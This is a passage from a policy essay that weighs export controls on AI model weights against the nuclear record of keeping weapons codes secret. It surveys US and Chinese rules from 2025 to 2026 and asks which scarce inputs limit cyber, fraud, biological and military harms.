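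These figures do not show a clear trend. The two groups used different tests, and closed models made an unusually large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. AISI warned that open models might not match that jump on the same schedule. For now, a fair estimate is that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, much less than the roughly two years MIT needed to replace MCNP.

American companies keep their best weights private mainly for their own reasons and would probably do so without an export rule, so the lag also doesn't measure what any law achieves. A rule adds delay only if it stops a company from publishing its weights or makes theft harder.

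Keeping weights private does not stop rivals from learning from a model either. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can do this by training a new model on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation. Weapons laboratories don't face this problem because they do not sell the output of their codes to the public. If the committee is right, American companies would lengthen the lag by being more careful about whom they sell access to, even if they did not change how they secure their weights.

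### The rule of 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the first American export control on AI model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open model. The department explained that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks".

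The second exemption put the idea of marginal risk into law, since a closed model would need no licence once open models had overtaken it. But in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

The rule judged models by the computing used to train them, a weakness that would soon have shown up anyway. Epoch AI has published estimates for several of these models, and more capable models score higher on its index.

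| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training calculations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

The rule would have covered Grok 4 and missed GPT-5, though the two were about equally good. Six months after Grok 4 came out, anyone could download a model that matched it and had needed about a hundredth of the computing. The thresholds for supercomputer exports had a similar problem. Epoch calls its computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty in the three models' scores is larger than the differences between them.

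### The order of June 2026

The next attempt was much blunter. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. MCNP's distributors follow a comparable citizenship rule, but they can take a couple of weeks to review each application.

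Anthropic had not published the weights of either model. The order went further than code controls normally do, because it restricted the use of a program that stayed on the company's computers.

The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, and the models were available again on July 1. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, took this as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while others offered comparable capabilities. That may be part of the explanation, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, so the government may have got what it wanted. Either way, the episode is poor evidence about delay, because three weeks is too short for anyone to have built a substitute.

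Export controls gave foreign customers a reason to look for alternatives. A July article in Lawfare described a lasting loss of trust and pointed to the Japanese company Sakana, which was advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". India had also looked for alternatives when it could not rely on American supercomputers. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as trying to avoid controlling either too little or too much, and argues that the consequences of too much control are just as serious but harder to explain.

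### The argument over open weights

By late July American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States has, a danger he thought did not depend on whether that government published the weights. Critics had accused Anthropic, which competes with free models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. His argument holds up regardless of the motive, since a ban on using Chinese weights in America would not slow Chinese developers.

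Think tanks and law journals took up the question in the autumn. On September 3 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, held a discussion called *The AI Open-Weight Debate* (2026). Its speakers came from the Council on Foreign Relations and from Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which both work with open models. The Lawfare articles were mostly about what the law could do. Khawam thought export controls could still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thought it unclear whether weights count as speech, and wanted free-speech protections in any licensing system. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked whether a government could implement a ban at all.

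An August article in Just Security argued for testing Chinese models and restricting some of them. It acknowledged that users can inspect open weights and run them on American hardware, so no data reaches China, but argued that this was not enough.

Beijing may make the decision that most affects the lag. CNAS (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release. On October 16 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Like the American rule of 2025, the draft exempts technology that developers have already published, and customers abroad could still use Chinese models over the internet.

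Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to continue releasing basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security and keep the most sensitive at home. Such a policy could lengthen the lag for dangerous capabilities much more than any American rule on weights has.

### From codes to weights

An opponent of controls on weights could argue from the nuclear record that they would burden honest users and delay hardly anyone else. No one has measured any delay from keeping weapons codes secret, and several states built their first weapons without one. When the United States restricted MCNP, other people wrote free programs that give nearly identical answers for reactors. An article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls on AI may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers on every continent are adapting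 and releasing models.

This argument combines the lack of a measured effect from keeping weapons codes secret with the existence of free substitutes for a transport code. Nobody is known to have published a substitute for a weapons design code, so the argument depends on whether model weights are more like a weapons code or a transport code.

Model weights are more like transport codes than weapons design codes in how easily others can replace them. AI developers publish many of their methods and can compare a new model with its rivals on public tests, which the writer of an open weapons code could not do. So the analogy between codes and weights holds in this respect, and substitutes for closed models have appeared faster than those for MCNP did.

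Models near the frontier, though, cost much more to produce than OpenMC, which a small university group wrote. Only a few companies can train such models, and they give the results away because it suits them or their government. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a response to its shortage of computing. If that reason disappeared, the supply of free models could shrink quickly, whereas OpenMC would survive the loss of any one sponsor.

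The lack of a measured effect does not show that secrecy has no effect, either for design codes or for model weights. There have been too few nuclear programmes for a delay of a few months to be detectable, and such a delay would matter more in AI, where a new model can be out of date within a year.

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than those on physical goods. Among the nuclear cases, MCNP and the Cray supercomputers fit that pattern. But the weapons codes are software too, and no foreign state is known to have built its first weapon with one. The difference is probably how many people hold copies. MCNP has tens of thousands of licensed users, while only cleared staff at a few laboratories can use the weapons codes. Even such limited access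 is not safe, as the Lee case showed. A company that keeps its weights on guarded computers is in the same position as the weapons laboratories and faces the same risk from its own staff.

Weights also differ from both kinds of code in what a thief gains. Someone who steals a weapons code still has to enrich uranium, the slowest part of building a bomb. Weights are the product of the training run, the slowest and most expensive task in AI. In that respect, stealing a frontier model's weights is more like stealing enriched uranium than stealing a code, except that the owner keeps the original and the thief can make unlimited copies. The thief would need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. This is the best reason to think that guarding weights could matter more than guarding codes did, at least against a government that is short of computing power.

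### What is scarce for each harm

Most of the evidence suggests that secrecy about weapons design codes did little to slow proliferation, because fissile material was scarcer. The same reasoning applies to model weights only where some other scarce input limits the harm, and whether one does depends on the harm.

Cyberattacks are the clearest case in which there may be no barrier other than access to the weights. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models it tested. Epoch AI reported in October that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Criminals can afford those sums. Attackers still need some skill, since GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which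 had no active defenders. But a better model reduces that need, so a control on weights could delay attackers by nearly the full lag between closed and open models.

Epoch's result also points to a risk in using the delay to prepare. The attackers' model worked from the published fixes, so a defender who repairs a program but is slow to deliver the update can temporarily make matters worse. The extra months help only if the fixes reach users.

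Fraud is probably limited by the supply of victims and ways of moving money. The August *Just Security* article reports that American models refused nearly all requests for help with romance and investment frauds, unlike comparable Chinese ones. But fraudsters could already write love letters without AI. AI adds risk by making fraud cheaper and possible in more languages, and the open models already on people's computers are good enough for that, so controls on the next model would do very little to reduce the risk.

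A biological attack takes materials and laboratory skill. The materials are easier to get than enriched uranium because many of them also have ordinary medical and research uses. Skill is therefore the more important barrier, so it matters a great deal whether AI can supply it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, describes bioterrorism as scarier than hacking but offers some reassurance in how bad most bioterrorists have been at it. It predicts that governments will act against open models long before hacking brings down the internet. That is plausible, but a government that bans open weights after a disaster cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

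Military competition between states depends on computing above all. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders say their country is about two years behind the United States because it lacks computing power. AsiaOne credits American chip controls with helping to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways round them, including smuggled chips and foreign data centres, according to the August *Just Security* article. Chips are the nearest thing in AI to fissile material because they are physical objects that few factories can make. Chip controls are therefore the better counterpart to the controls that limited most nuclear programmes.

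| Harm | Scarcest input apart from the model | What keeping weights private could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Little, beyond some skill | Most of the lag, if defenders use it |
| Fraud | Victims and ways to move money | Very little |
| Biological attack | Laboratory skill, then materials | Depends on how much skill the model supplies |
| Military use by a rival state | Computing power | Possibly a lot, if it prevents theft |
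| A first nuclear weapon | Fissile material | Little, unless the model helps to produce the material |

Computing power is a barrier only for the most capable models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A government could limit who trains the strongest models by controlling chips, but those controls could not stop a small group from running a model as capable as last year's best.

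### Whether AI can supply tacit knowledge

An AI model that can answer questions about a user's own problem might supply some of the tacit knowledge that past nuclear programmes lacked. An experienced adviser could have assessed Libya's weapon documents or told Hamza's group in Iraq which published figures to trust, and people increasingly use AI models as advisers.

There is some evidence that models have such expertise. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models frequently outperformed human experts on biology. The companies had little to gain by exaggerating a danger in their own products, though such results also make the models look impressive.

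Laboratory work takes more than the ability to answer questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, against nearly 7 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and best at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent of the others.

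The trial is the most direct evidence available on whether AI can replace hands-on skill, and it suggests that AI mostly could not in mid-2025. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year out of date. It also tested beginners, whereas a government building a weapon would have trained scientists, who know what to ask and can tell when an answer looks wrong.

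For such people, the tests of AI agents using PHITS, the Japanese transport code, are more informative. The agents could do advanced users' work but did not always notice when their answers were wrong. They lacked the judgement that MacKenzie and Spinardi's weapons designers relied on to decide when to trust a code. Much of what those designers knew also came from secret test explosions, so a model could not have learned it from public training data.

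If AI does replace some tacit knowledge, it may help nuclear programmes more with producing fissile material than with design. Producing the material determined how long most programmes took, and a model that helped engineers find faults like the Iranian centrifuge mistake more quickly would speed it up. Keeping weapons codes secret would not prevent this, because such help requires no weapons code. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for such questions and cut off the customer. Nobody can do this for a model that runs on the user's own computer, so the companies' monitoring helps only while their models are clearly better than those users can run themselves.
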